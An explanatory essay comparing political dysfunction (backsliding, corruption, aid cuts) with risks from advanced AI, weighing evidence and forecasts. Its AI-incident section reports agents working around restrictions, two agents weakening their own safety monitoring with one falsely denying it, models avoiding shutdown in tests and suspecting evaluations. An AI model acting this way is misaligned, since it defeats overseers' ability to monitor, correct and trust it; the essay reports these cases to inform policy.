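# Political dysfunction and the risks from advanced AI: which matters more, and does each make the other worse?

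## What is being compared, and what would "outweigh" or "compound" mean?

Efforts to address political dysfunction and the dangers of advanced AI compete for the same limited attention, money and talent. Some people think corruption, gridlock and the decline of democracy do more harm than AI will, or are more certain to do it. Others think AI could cause a catastrophe larger than any ordinary political failure. Many suspect that each problem makes the other worse. Much of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because people use "outweigh" and "compound" in different senses.

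Jacob Coxon and David Sirota spoke out in the same week of September 2026, but they want effort directed at different problems. Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (Merchant, 2026) reported his claim that almost everyone at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI sees a decent chance that their systems could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. According to *Only a few people win from AI hysteria everyone else loses*, a hostile opinion piece in The Daily Wire, Coxon wants governments to slow AI down and regulate it at home and internationally.

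Sirota, an American journalist, put corruption first. Sirota (2026) argued that liability laws have limited the risks of new technologies before, so lawmakers could limit AI too, but that the technology industry has bought enough influence to make politicians block the limits. If each man could direct a year of other people's work, Coxon would presumably spend it on AI safety and Sirota on anti-corruption reform.

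### Five kinds of political dysfunction

Political dysfunction means a lasting failure of political institutions to find out what people need, agree on action and carry it out. One bad law or lost vote doesn't qualify. Political dysfunction takes at least five forms, which call for different remedies.

Gridlock and weak state capacity can both leave a government unable to act. Gridlock means that politicians cannot agree, as in the autumn of 2025, when the US Congress could not agree on a funding bill and much of the federal government closed for 43 days. Where state capacity is weak, politicians may agree, but the government lacks the staff, expertise, money or enforcement to follow through. On AI, the more common shortage is expertise. Most countries, including many rich ones, cannot assess the most capable models for themselves, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the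 Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The General Assembly set up the panel in 2025.

Corruption is the use of public office for private gain. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the regulator or legislature that should oversee it. Both happened in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy sent about $60 million to a group controlled by Larry Householder, speaker of the state's House of Representatives, who in 2019 pushed through a billion-dollar rescue of two nuclear plants. A federal jury convicted him in 2023. Capture can also happen without a crime, because campaign donations and the prospect of a job in the industry can have much the same effect.

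Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, press freedom and other limits on rulers, usually by leaders who won office fairly. After Hungary's Fidesz party won the 2010 election, it used its two-thirds majority in parliament to pass a new constitution, redraw the electoral districts and cut the retirement age of judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges.

Polarisation and distrust are failures among citizens as much as among officials. Rival camps come to see each other's victories as intolerable, and people stop believing accurate election results. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes one effect of this distrust after the 2020 US election. Coordinated activists flooded local offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections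 to finding documents.

Cooperation between states fails when governments share an interest but cannot secure it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, because talks on verification collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Even a successful anti-corruption campaign would do little to solve that problem. So a proposal to fix politics first needs to specify which political failure it would fix.

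### Advanced AI and its four kinds of risk

Advanced AI here means systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work, or are now close to doing so. In late 2026 the leading systems are well ahead of most experts at some tasks and behind them at others. During a ten-day period in November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Anthropic's newest models, before their release that month, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, now finish 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their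 own, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), but they fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. AI systems are also weaker at tasks that require judgement than at problems with checkable answers. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new tests, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

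The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of such systems into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread use across society. Comparing these risks with politics requires slightly different categories, because the systemic risks include two separate political harms, concentration of power and slow social erosion.

Misuse is the simplest kind of risk, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm. In January 2024, someone used a synthetic copy of President Biden's voice to tell an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters to skip the primary and save their vote for November. Using AI to make weapons would be a much more severe form of misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or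 chemical weapon.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the usual reasoning. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a system. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has more resources, so one with a badly specified goal may resist correction. If it is also far more capable than its overseers, it may succeed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) widens the idea to include cases where people lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

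In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities this would require, using evidence from before December 2025. By July, the United Nations panel had written that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not exist, and that some systems had violated safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first group and co-chairs the second, so the two assessments are not independent. On CNN, Coxon cited the "Hugging Face" incident, in which AI agents broke containment and hacked a well-known website. The Daily Wire mocked his alarm but accepted that the incident was real.

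AI can shift power towards whoever runs it even when it works exactly as they intend, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. According to the United Nations panel, 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers is already in the United States, and 15% is in China. But concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. As the paper rightly argues, anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence turns harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

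*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how a society can erode slowly rather than in a single disaster, as smaller disruptions accumulate and weaken it until some critical event makes it collapse. In one path, capable AI displaces human labour, and people lose the means to support themselves and, with them, their autonomy. If this continues far enough, the result is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

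These last two kinds are political harms with AI among the causes, so the two sides of the comparison overlap. If a president uses AI surveillance to make removal from office impossible, that could be classed as democratic backsliding or as AI risk, and classing it as both would count the same harm twice. A workable rule is to ask whether the harm would have happened without advanced AI, though nobody can rerun history to check. People who worry about AI also disagree about where the boundary lies. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found eight speakers who placed the danger in human misuse rather than in autonomous AI, and seven who feared that concentrated AI power would enable authoritarian control. For people with either view, bad politics is a large part of AI risk.

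In its broad sense, "existential risk" covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including a tyranny that nobody can undo. Swoboda and colleagues found that both critics and believers switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential", and they prefer to reserve "existential" for extinction, since most of the public argument is about that. The choice matters more here than in most debates because, on the extinction-only reading, a permanent worldwide dictatorship isn't an existential risk, and political risk looks smaller by definition. The broad reading suits this comparison better because it includes the worst political outcome.

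### Four meanings of "outweighs"

In a hypothetical village of 1,000 people, a contaminated well kills about five people a year. Upstream, builders are finishing a dam that may be unsound. The reservoir will fill in three years, and if the dam then bursts, everyone in the village will die.

The dam outweighs the well in size, with 1,000 possible deaths against five a year. The well is the more certain danger because it is already killing villagers. It also looks more urgent, because more people die with every month of delay, while the dam can't hurt anyone for three years. Now suppose the health ministry has paid for a new well and contractors are digging as fast as they can, but nobody has paid for an inspection of the dam. The next $1,000 should then go to the dam. Without the ministry's funding, there would be a good case for spending the money on the well instead, even though neither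 danger has changed.

In much of the dispute over AI and politics, people are answering different questions on this list. Coxon's claim is mostly about the size of the danger, and it includes a deadline. The technology journalist Karl Bode's reply is about certainty. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) calls extinction by software an unsubstantiated claim that distracts from the deadlier reality that American regulators no longer function. Both could be right, since a danger can be larger and also less certain. Bode's target is also narrower than his title suggests. He grants that people may use AI agents to develop bioweapons or take down a power grid. He attacks the idea of software gaining human-level awareness, which the argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct does not require.

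We tend to be more certain about the older problem. Centuries of court records document corruption, whereas a new danger has little evidence behind it almost by definition. Outsiders also see only part of the evidence on AI. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

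Urgency is the hardest of the four to define, because it can mean that harm is happening now or that the chance to prevent it is about to close. If the dam's concrete sets next month and nobody can repair it afterwards, the dam is urgent long before it is dangerous. Many people who put AI first reason like this, and the pace of development gives them some support. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's central estimate that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. The chance to prevent political harm can close too. Once a governing party controls the courts and the electoral commission, the next election may come too late for voters to prevent the harm.

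Where additional effort would do the most good depends on how many people already work on a problem and whether one more would change anything, which the other three questions leave out. A lawyer who believes that AI is the larger danger can sensibly spend the year prosecuting bribery if that is what they are good at.

### Two meanings of "compounds"

The first meaning is that AI makes politics worse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give an example. Writing a comment on a proposed regulation used to take an evening, which kept the number of comments low enough for officials to read. With AI, one person can send thousands of different, plausible comments with almost no effort. The agency must then shut people out or stop reading the comments properly. This can happen even if every model does what its user asked. AI makes it easier to exploit a weakness that already existed, as shown by Maricopa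 County's flood of requests, which needed no advanced AI.

The second meaning is that bad politics makes AI more dangerous. A captured legislature blocks safety rules, a regulator without engineers cannot enforce the rules it has, and states that do not trust each other race to develop AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a technical version, in which outside pressures reward rushed deployment and so make a system more likely to pursue the wrong goals. If both effects are strong, they could form a loop in which AI weakens regulators and weaker regulators let through riskier AI. People often treat evidence for one effect as evidence for the loop, which requires both.

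A problem can compound another problem that outweighs it. In the village example, the council might be so divided that it never votes to hire a dam inspector. The division kills nobody directly and is a much smaller danger than a burst dam, but it may be the reason the dam bursts. A condition like this, which makes a catastrophe more likely without itself causing one, is called a risk factor. Fixing the council might even be the cheapest way to make the dam safe.

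Sirota's claim that corruption is the "real" existential risk is hard to defend literally, since bribery has existed for most of recorded history and humanity has survived. His explanation supports a more plausible claim, that corruption is a risk factor for the danger that worries Coxon, because he says it stops people from taking simple steps to keep AI under control. Coxon is asking governments to regulate AI and slow it down, which only works if they can still pass and enforce such a law.

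## How large and how certain is each danger, taken alone?

Nobody has measured political dysfunction as a whole. The best-known figures cover only democratic backsliding, though a few studies also estimate the deaths and lost growth that follow bad government. The evidence on AI is thinner. It consists of some incidents that have done little damage so far and many opinions about a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

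### How far has democracy declined?

Many news stories about democratic decline rely on one of two yearly sets of scores. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks experts on each country's politics to rate features of the system, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media. Five or more experts usually rate each feature, and a statistical model turns their ratings into indices from 0 to 1. The Liberal Democracy Index covers elections and the courts, legislatures and legal rights that restrain a government between elections. For *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), analysts at Freedom House, an American non-profit, gave 195 countries up to 4 points on each of 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties, for a maximum score of 100.

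Both organisations found more decline than improvement in 2025. Freedom House counted 54 countries where freedom declined and 35 where it improved, and declines have outnumbered improvements every year for two decades. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which uses the V-Dem data, lists 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic. It puts the share of the world's people living in autocracies at 74%, up from 50% in 2005.

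One country's change of category accounts for most of that 24-point rise. India, which has nearly 18% of the world's population, counted as a democracy in 2005 and counts as an autocracy now. Weighting by population also affects the averages. Nord and colleagues report that the level of democracy for the average person is back where it was in 1978, while the level for the average country is back where it was in 1995, about 10% below a peak in 2012. When V-Dem's steering committee released the same data, it wrote that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015. These findings are consistent because several very large countries have declined a lot, while most countries have changed little.

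The United States' score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in the 2025 data, the largest fall of any country. It was about three times the next-largest and the steepest in American history back to 1789. Other organisations recorded much smaller falls. On a common 100-point scale, the V-Dem score fell 18 points in a year, Freedom House's fell 3 and the Economist Intelligence Unit's fell 2, based on scores listed by Pew Research Center. Freedom House still rates the country Free, but V-Dem no longer classes it as a liberal democracy, as The New Republic's *A Shocking Third Report Gives U.S. Democracy Another Terrible Score* pointed out.

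Much of the gap probably comes from what each index counts. The V-Dem index gives a lot of weight to whether other institutions restrain the president, and Nord and colleagues report that the score for legislative constraints lost a third of its value in 2025. The election scores hardly moved, but the experts rate elections only in years that have one, so the 2025 figures still describe the 2024 vote. V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the American score, and even the top of that range is well below the 2024 estimate. The decline is clear, but its size depends heavily on how one defines democracy.

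A more basic criticism is that the experts' standards may have shifted. Little and Meng (2024) point out in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that the V-Dem model corrects for experts who mark harshly or leniently, but assumes that their standards stay the same from year to year. After a decade of headlines about democracy in crisis, an expert might give a 2 to an election that would have earned a 3 in 2005. Little and Meng therefore looked for facts that need almost no judgement to record. They found that ruling parties lose elections about as often as they did in the late 1990s, that winners' vote shares have, if anything, fallen, and that leaders evade term limits no more often than before. Governments jail more journalists than in the early 2000s, but fewer journalists are killed for their work.

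Little and Meng accept that Hungary and Venezuela have backslid, but doubt that the world as a whole has. Defenders of the indices answer that democracy is more than elections, and that a careful autocrat leaves elections in place and attacks the courts and newspapers, where only expert judgement can detect the damage. They may well be right, but this makes the claim of worldwide backsliding hard to test. In a rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng note that none of their critics disputed the finding about electoral competition. However, their election data stop in 2020, so they don't cover the United States in 2025. There is good evidence of serious backsliding in particular countries, some of them very large, but not of a general worldwide collapse.

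Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 76 have stayed Free ever since, so about one in eight lost that status within 20 years. Countries rated Partly Free, the middle category, did much worse. Nineteen fell to Not Free, and only nine rose to Free and stayed there. Even countries that started with high scores have declined. Hungary and the United States both scored 93 in 2005, but Hungary now scores 65 and the United States 81. Ten of the 18 countries that Nord and colleagues list as democratising are recovering from an earlier decline.

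Neither index would capture most other kinds of political dysfunction. Freedom House assesses people's freedoms, not how well their government performs. It did count the long shutdown of 2025 against the United States, so its scores can reflect some gridlock. But a country could score 95 and still take ten years to approve a power line, and no country's score falls when arms-control talks collapse.

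### What does bad government cost?

A lower score doesn't measure how much harm the decline did. To measure that, researchers have to estimate what would have happened to the same country under different politics. They can't observe this counterfactual, so every figure below depends on how they estimated it.

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) estimated that a country that becomes a democracy is about 20% richer per person after 25 years than it would otherwise have been, or roughly 0.7% of extra growth a year. The main difficulty is that dictatorships tend to fall during economic slumps, so a new democracy starts out poor for reasons unrelated to democracy. To deal with this, the researchers took account of each country's recent economic history, using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Their method works if the countries that democratised were otherwise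 on the same path as countries with similar recent histories that did not.

As a check, Acemoglu and his colleagues used the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves, with a country more likely to democratise when its neighbours do, whatever the state of its own economy. This method gave an effect of about 25%. The gain arrives slowly. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years.

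The 20% now looks too high. Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, reanalysed the same data and questioned the main method's assumption that global technological progress raises every country's income at the same rate. It hasn't done so in South Korea and Chad, for example. When they let the rate differ between countries, the long-run effect of democracy fell from about 21% to between 4% and 6%. The margin of error around one of these estimates runs from about minus 1% to plus 13%. They had to leave out 27 countries with short records, but leaving them out made almost no difference by itself.

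All of their estimates are still positive, so democracy probably helps growth, though nobody knows well by how much. Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) had already pointed out that the democracies in the original sample were about four times as rich as the other countries, and that even a 20% effect explains very little of that gap.

These numbers also don't measure the cost of American backsliding. Acemoglu and colleagues classify each country as either a democracy or not, and a country counts as one if Freedom House rates it at least partly free and another index gives it a positive score. A fall from 84 to 81 on Freedom House's scale would not change the classification. Their main model also assumes that losing democracy has an equal and opposite effect to gaining it, which may not be true of a rich country with strong companies and universities.

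The evidence on health is somewhat firmer about what matters. *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky, Templin and colleagues, 2019) studied 15 countries that became democracies between 1980 and 2000 and remained so. It compared each one with a weighted average of countries drawn from 55 that had stayed autocratic, with the weights chosen to match the democracy's wealth, schooling, urban population and child mortality. Ten years after the transition, life expectancy at age 15, excluding the effects of HIV, was 3% higher in the democracies than in the comparison averages. For a 15-year-old who would otherwise live another 55 years, that is more than a year and a half of extra life.

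This design cannot separate the effects of democracy from those of anything else that changed at the transition, such as the end of a war or the arrival of foreign investment. Some autocracies also did very well, including Ethiopia and Rwanda, which each added at least ten years to life expectancy between 1996 and 2016 with heavy support from foreign aid. Bollyky and colleagues found the benefits of democracy mainly in conditions that donors neglect, such as heart disease and road injuries, for which a government has to build and pay for a health system itself.

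They then removed the components of democracy from their measure one at a time. When they removed free and fair elections, the measure's link with deaths from chronic disease and injuries disappeared. Little and Meng found competitive elections largely intact, so a fall in a broad democracy index doesn't translate directly into deaths.

By far the largest recent numbers come from cuts to foreign aid. The US government finished dismantling USAID, its main aid agency, in July 2025. In The Lancet that summer, Cavalcanti, de Oliveira Ferreira de Sales and colleagues estimated how USAID money had affected death rates in poorer countries over two decades. From this they projected about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (range 8.5 to 19.7 million), including 4.5 million children under five, compared with a world in which the funding continued. ISGlobal, the Barcelona health institute that publicised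 the study, cautioned that the outcome could change depending on how governments and institutions respond. If a health ministry pays for HIV drugs itself, for example, many of the projected deaths will be avoided.

*Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), a later study in The Lancet Global Health, gives a different figure because it covers aid in general. That aid reached a record $250 billion in 2023, before several large donors announced cuts, according to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*. The study's model projects 9.4 million additional deaths by 2030 if recent cuts continue at the same pace, and 22.6 million under much deeper cuts. The baseline is aid held at its 2023 level, Egypt Independent reported. The 9.4 million is therefore not a downward revision of the 14 million, and adding the two would count many of the same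 people twice.

Nobody has counted the actual deaths. In Madison365's *One year on from dismantling of USAID*, Jeremy Konyndyk, president of Refugees International, is confident that the cuts are already killing people, but he also says that clinics that used to record deaths have closed. Lee Crawfurd of the Center for Global Development, who did not work on the study, advises caution about the precise numbers in the same article. That seems right, because the ranges in these papers cover uncertainty inside the models and can't cover everything that governments might do in response.

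The aid cuts also may not count as political dysfunction, since an elected government can decide to spend less abroad and its voters may approve. They arguably do count, because the White House closed an agency that Congress had established in law, and because the people most affected can't vote in US elections. Readers who find this unconvincing can leave out the aid figures, but the political side of the comparison then loses its largest recent number.

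Political failure can kill tens of millions of people without any new technology, though it has never come close to killing everyone. From 1959 to 1961, famine killed somewhere between 15 and 45 million people in China after local officials reported harvests that did not exist and the state took grain based on those reports.

### What have AI systems done so far?

No AI system has caused harm on anything like that scale. The evidence so far is a series of incidents that the leading companies disclosed in the autumn of 2026. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*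 (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that acted on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

The damage was slight. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, though he called the incident unacceptable, and Anthropic described the impact of its own cases as minimal. These incidents matter because they resemble early steps towards loss of control. The closest match is a case OpenAI described on 20 October, in which two agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI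 suggested that the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

We can't calculate a rate from any of this, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks the agents attempted, and even the companies don't know how many cases went undetected. A company that looks harder will also find more cases, so a rising count could mean worse behaviour or better monitoring.

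Laboratory tests should help to measure the danger from advanced AI, but a growing problem is that a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Suspicion doesn't necessarily change behaviour, and the finding doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but it makes good results in such tests weaker evidence of safety.

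### How likely do people think a catastrophe is?

The published probabilities come from asking people, because something that has never happened has no past rate to calculate from. Their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

People still quote the estimates that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published in 2020, before most people had heard of large language models. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he broke the AI figure into two guesses. He gave a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within 100 years, and a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future if they do, which together give 10%.

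Ord also thought that great-power war adds more than one percentage point of existential risk over the century. His estimates are rare in putting a political failure and AI on the same scale, and they make the risk from AI several times larger. But they are one person's judgement, and great-power war is only one kind of political failure. The democracy indices don't help with this comparison, because neither includes a probability of permanent worldwide tyranny.

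In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts argued for months with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range predictions. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, the medians were about 2% and 12%. The arguments barely changed either group's forecasts. The tournament ended just before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures are dated.

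*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger and slightly more recent survey, from October 2023, though it too predates the current systems. The survey questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and gave different researchers different wordings. Some were asked how likely they thought "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species was, with no deadline, and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked about the same outcome, but only if it came from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median was 10%, even though this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. With a limit of 100 years added, the median was 5%.

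People who give a higher probability to a narrow event than to a broader one that includes it are not reporting a settled belief. The 5% and 10% show that many researchers take the danger seriously, and I would not conclude more from them. They also can't be compared directly with the tournament's figures, because the survey's definition of catastrophe includes a world in which people survive but permanently lose power, and the tournament's definition of extinction does not. Coxon's claim about his colleagues at Anthropic doesn't include a number.

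Most forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public missed by the most, AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

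Forecasters who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the danger, as Ord's two guesses show. Their record is evidence about whether people will build something more intelligent than humanity. Someone who now thinks this nearly certain, and who keeps Ord's 20% for what happens next, ends up near 20% overall instead of 10%. But an AI's mathematics score is very little evidence about whether the 20% was right. Fast progress might raise it, because people have less time to learn how to keep such systems under control. It might also lower it, if AI turns out to be good at safety research. Forecasters who expected too little from AI companies' models may also have expected too little from the companies' safeguards.

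Todd's results are a good reason to distrust very low estimates that relied on slow progress, but we can't tell from them how much higher the estimates should be.

### Would people be able to stop it in time?

Some sceptics think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction, even if it surpasses people at almost everything. The most detailed version of this case is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema magazine by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. It responds to a May 2023 statement in which leading researchers called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

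They start from how one species has wiped out another, by competing for the same resources, hunting it, or changing the environment it needed. They argue that AI does not compete with us for resources, since people supply its electricity, chips and buildings. To manage without people, AI would need mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories that run without human labour, and robotics has advanced much more slowly than software. AI could kill enormous numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build such systems and hand over control. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people choose to build.

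Richards and colleagues call each of these a checkpoint, a visible change that would warn people long before extinction became possible and give them a chance to intervene. They don't rule out extinction, but they think it is unlikely enough that it should not rank with pandemics and nuclear war.

This argument is better than most dismissals of AI risk because it identifies a warning sign that would be hard to miss, a fully automated supply chain. It also exposes a gap in many accounts of extinction, which move quickly from "the AI is much smarter than us" to "we are all dead" with little explanation of who would keep the power stations running.

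However, a checkpoint only helps if someone notices the change, has the authority to stop it and is willing to accept the losses. People have to build data centres, as the essay says, but companies are building them as fast as they can and would lose a great deal of money by stopping. Even the ban on biological weapons still has no inspectors. Checkpoints may also be harder to notice than the essay assumes, because some agents weaken their own monitoring and some models can tell when they may be in a test.

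The argument also addresses only part of the danger. An AI system that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive, but that dependence does not protect against a person who uses AI to design a pathogen or a ruler who uses it to stay in power forever. Neither of them needs a factory that runs itself. Richards and colleagues accept that misused or badly designed AI could kill millions.

The safety the checkpoints provide therefore depends on the governments and companies in charge of them at the time. Any estimate of AI risk "taken alone" includes a guess about how well those institutions will work.

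### Observed, modelled and judged claims

In the table below, "observed" means somebody recorded the event, "modelled" means researchers calculated the figure from past data and an assumed counterfactual, and "judged" means people gave their considered opinion. The democracy scores are judged, which people can easily forget when they contrast hard evidence about politics with speculation about AI. No AI claim is labelled "modelled", because such a calculation needs data from past catastrophes.

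| Kind | Danger | Claim | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Politics | Violence around Tanzania's 2025 election killed at least 1,000 people, according to Freedom House | One country and one year |
| Observed | Politics | Ruling parties lose elections about as often as in the late 1990s, according to Little and Meng | Election data stop in 2020 |
| Observed | AI | OpenAI had published 19 cases of agent misbehaviour by mid-October 2026 | Unknown number of tasks and of undetected cases |
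| Observed | AI | Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test in 96% of cases, according to the UK AI Security Institute | Suspicion may not change behaviour |
| Modelled | Politics | Democracy raises income per person by about 20% in the long run, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, or by 4% to 6%, according to Pesaran and Smith | Depends on assumptions about growth trends; the lower figures may be zero |
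| Modelled | Politics | Adult life expectancy is 3% higher ten years after a transition to democracy, according to Bollyky and colleagues | Only 15 countries, where other things changed too |
| Modelled | Politics | The end of USAID funding leads to about 14 million extra deaths by 2030, according to Cavalcanti and colleagues | Depends on how much of the gap others fill |
| Modelled | Politics | Wider aid cuts lead to between 9.4 and 22.6 million extra deaths by 2030, according to *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* | Depends on how deep the cuts go |
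| Judged | Politics | American democracy fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a year, according to V-Dem | Other indices show a much smaller fall |
| Judged | AI | The chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century is 10%, according to Ord in 2020 | One person's estimate, from before current systems |
| Judged | AI | The chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 is 0.38% (superforecasters) or 3% (AI experts), according to the 2022 tournament | Participants badly underestimated AI progress |
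| Judged | AI | The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is 5% to 10%, according to researchers in 2023 | Answers shift with the wording |
| Judged | AI | People will have several chances to intervene before any extinction, according to Richards and colleagues | Somebody has to notice and act |

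## What is the case for putting political problems first, and what is the reply?

People who would fix politics before working on AI catastrophe give four main reasons. Bad politics is certainly doing harm, while an AI catastrophe may never happen. People who are suffering now should be helped first. The danger in AI comes from how people behave, not from the software. Institutions that worked properly could deal with AI along with other problems. These reasons don't depend on each other, and few people hold all four.

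People who put political problems first are comparing different things. When Karl Bode writes that American regulators no longer function, he means regulation in general. Others compare a future AI catastrophe with the harm AI already does, which is a reason to put politics first only if the present harm is a political failure, as it often is. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, writes that the US military relied too heavily on AI to choose targets in Iran and bombed an elementary school, killing more than 100 children. He adds that UnitedHealth, an American insurer, allegedly used a model with a very high error rate to deny claims. If he is right, the software made mistakes in both cases, but an institution chose to act on its output without enough checking.

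### Is it better to work on the harm that is certain?

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) is a good example of the argument from certainty. It accepts that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could be extremely dangerous. It also accepts that nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend. But superintelligence seemed remote in July 2025, so it recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks.

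The Brookings case depended on three claims about AI progress. The first was that training bigger models on more data had hit a wall. The second was that 76% of 475 AI researchers surveyed doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. The third was that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research, even at the level of an ordinary technician.

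The claim about AI research was out of date within 18 months. Agents now finish some research tasks on their own, and Anthropic's models are improving faster than before. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, attributes most of that speed-up to AI doing more of the work. Progress has also continued past the point where it was supposed to stall. The surveyed researchers may still be right, because companies have changed their training methods as well as enlarging their models. But the Brookings author also wrote that safety measures would become necessary as general intelligence came closer. By that reasoning, the events of 2026 are a reason to do more about AI catastrophe.

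The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have an objection that doesn't rely on slow progress. *At a glance*, an index of their work, lists a 2024 essay whose title states that AI existential risk probabilities "are too unreliable to inform policy". AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns for accountability in the use of algorithms, makes a similar complaint in its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Müller and Spielkamp point out there that we learn the odds of a coin toss by tossing coins, whereas a poll about superintelligence only collects opinions about something unprecedented. Turning those opinions into percentages makes them look like measurements. The researchers who gave a narrow event twice the probability of a broader one illustrate the problem well.

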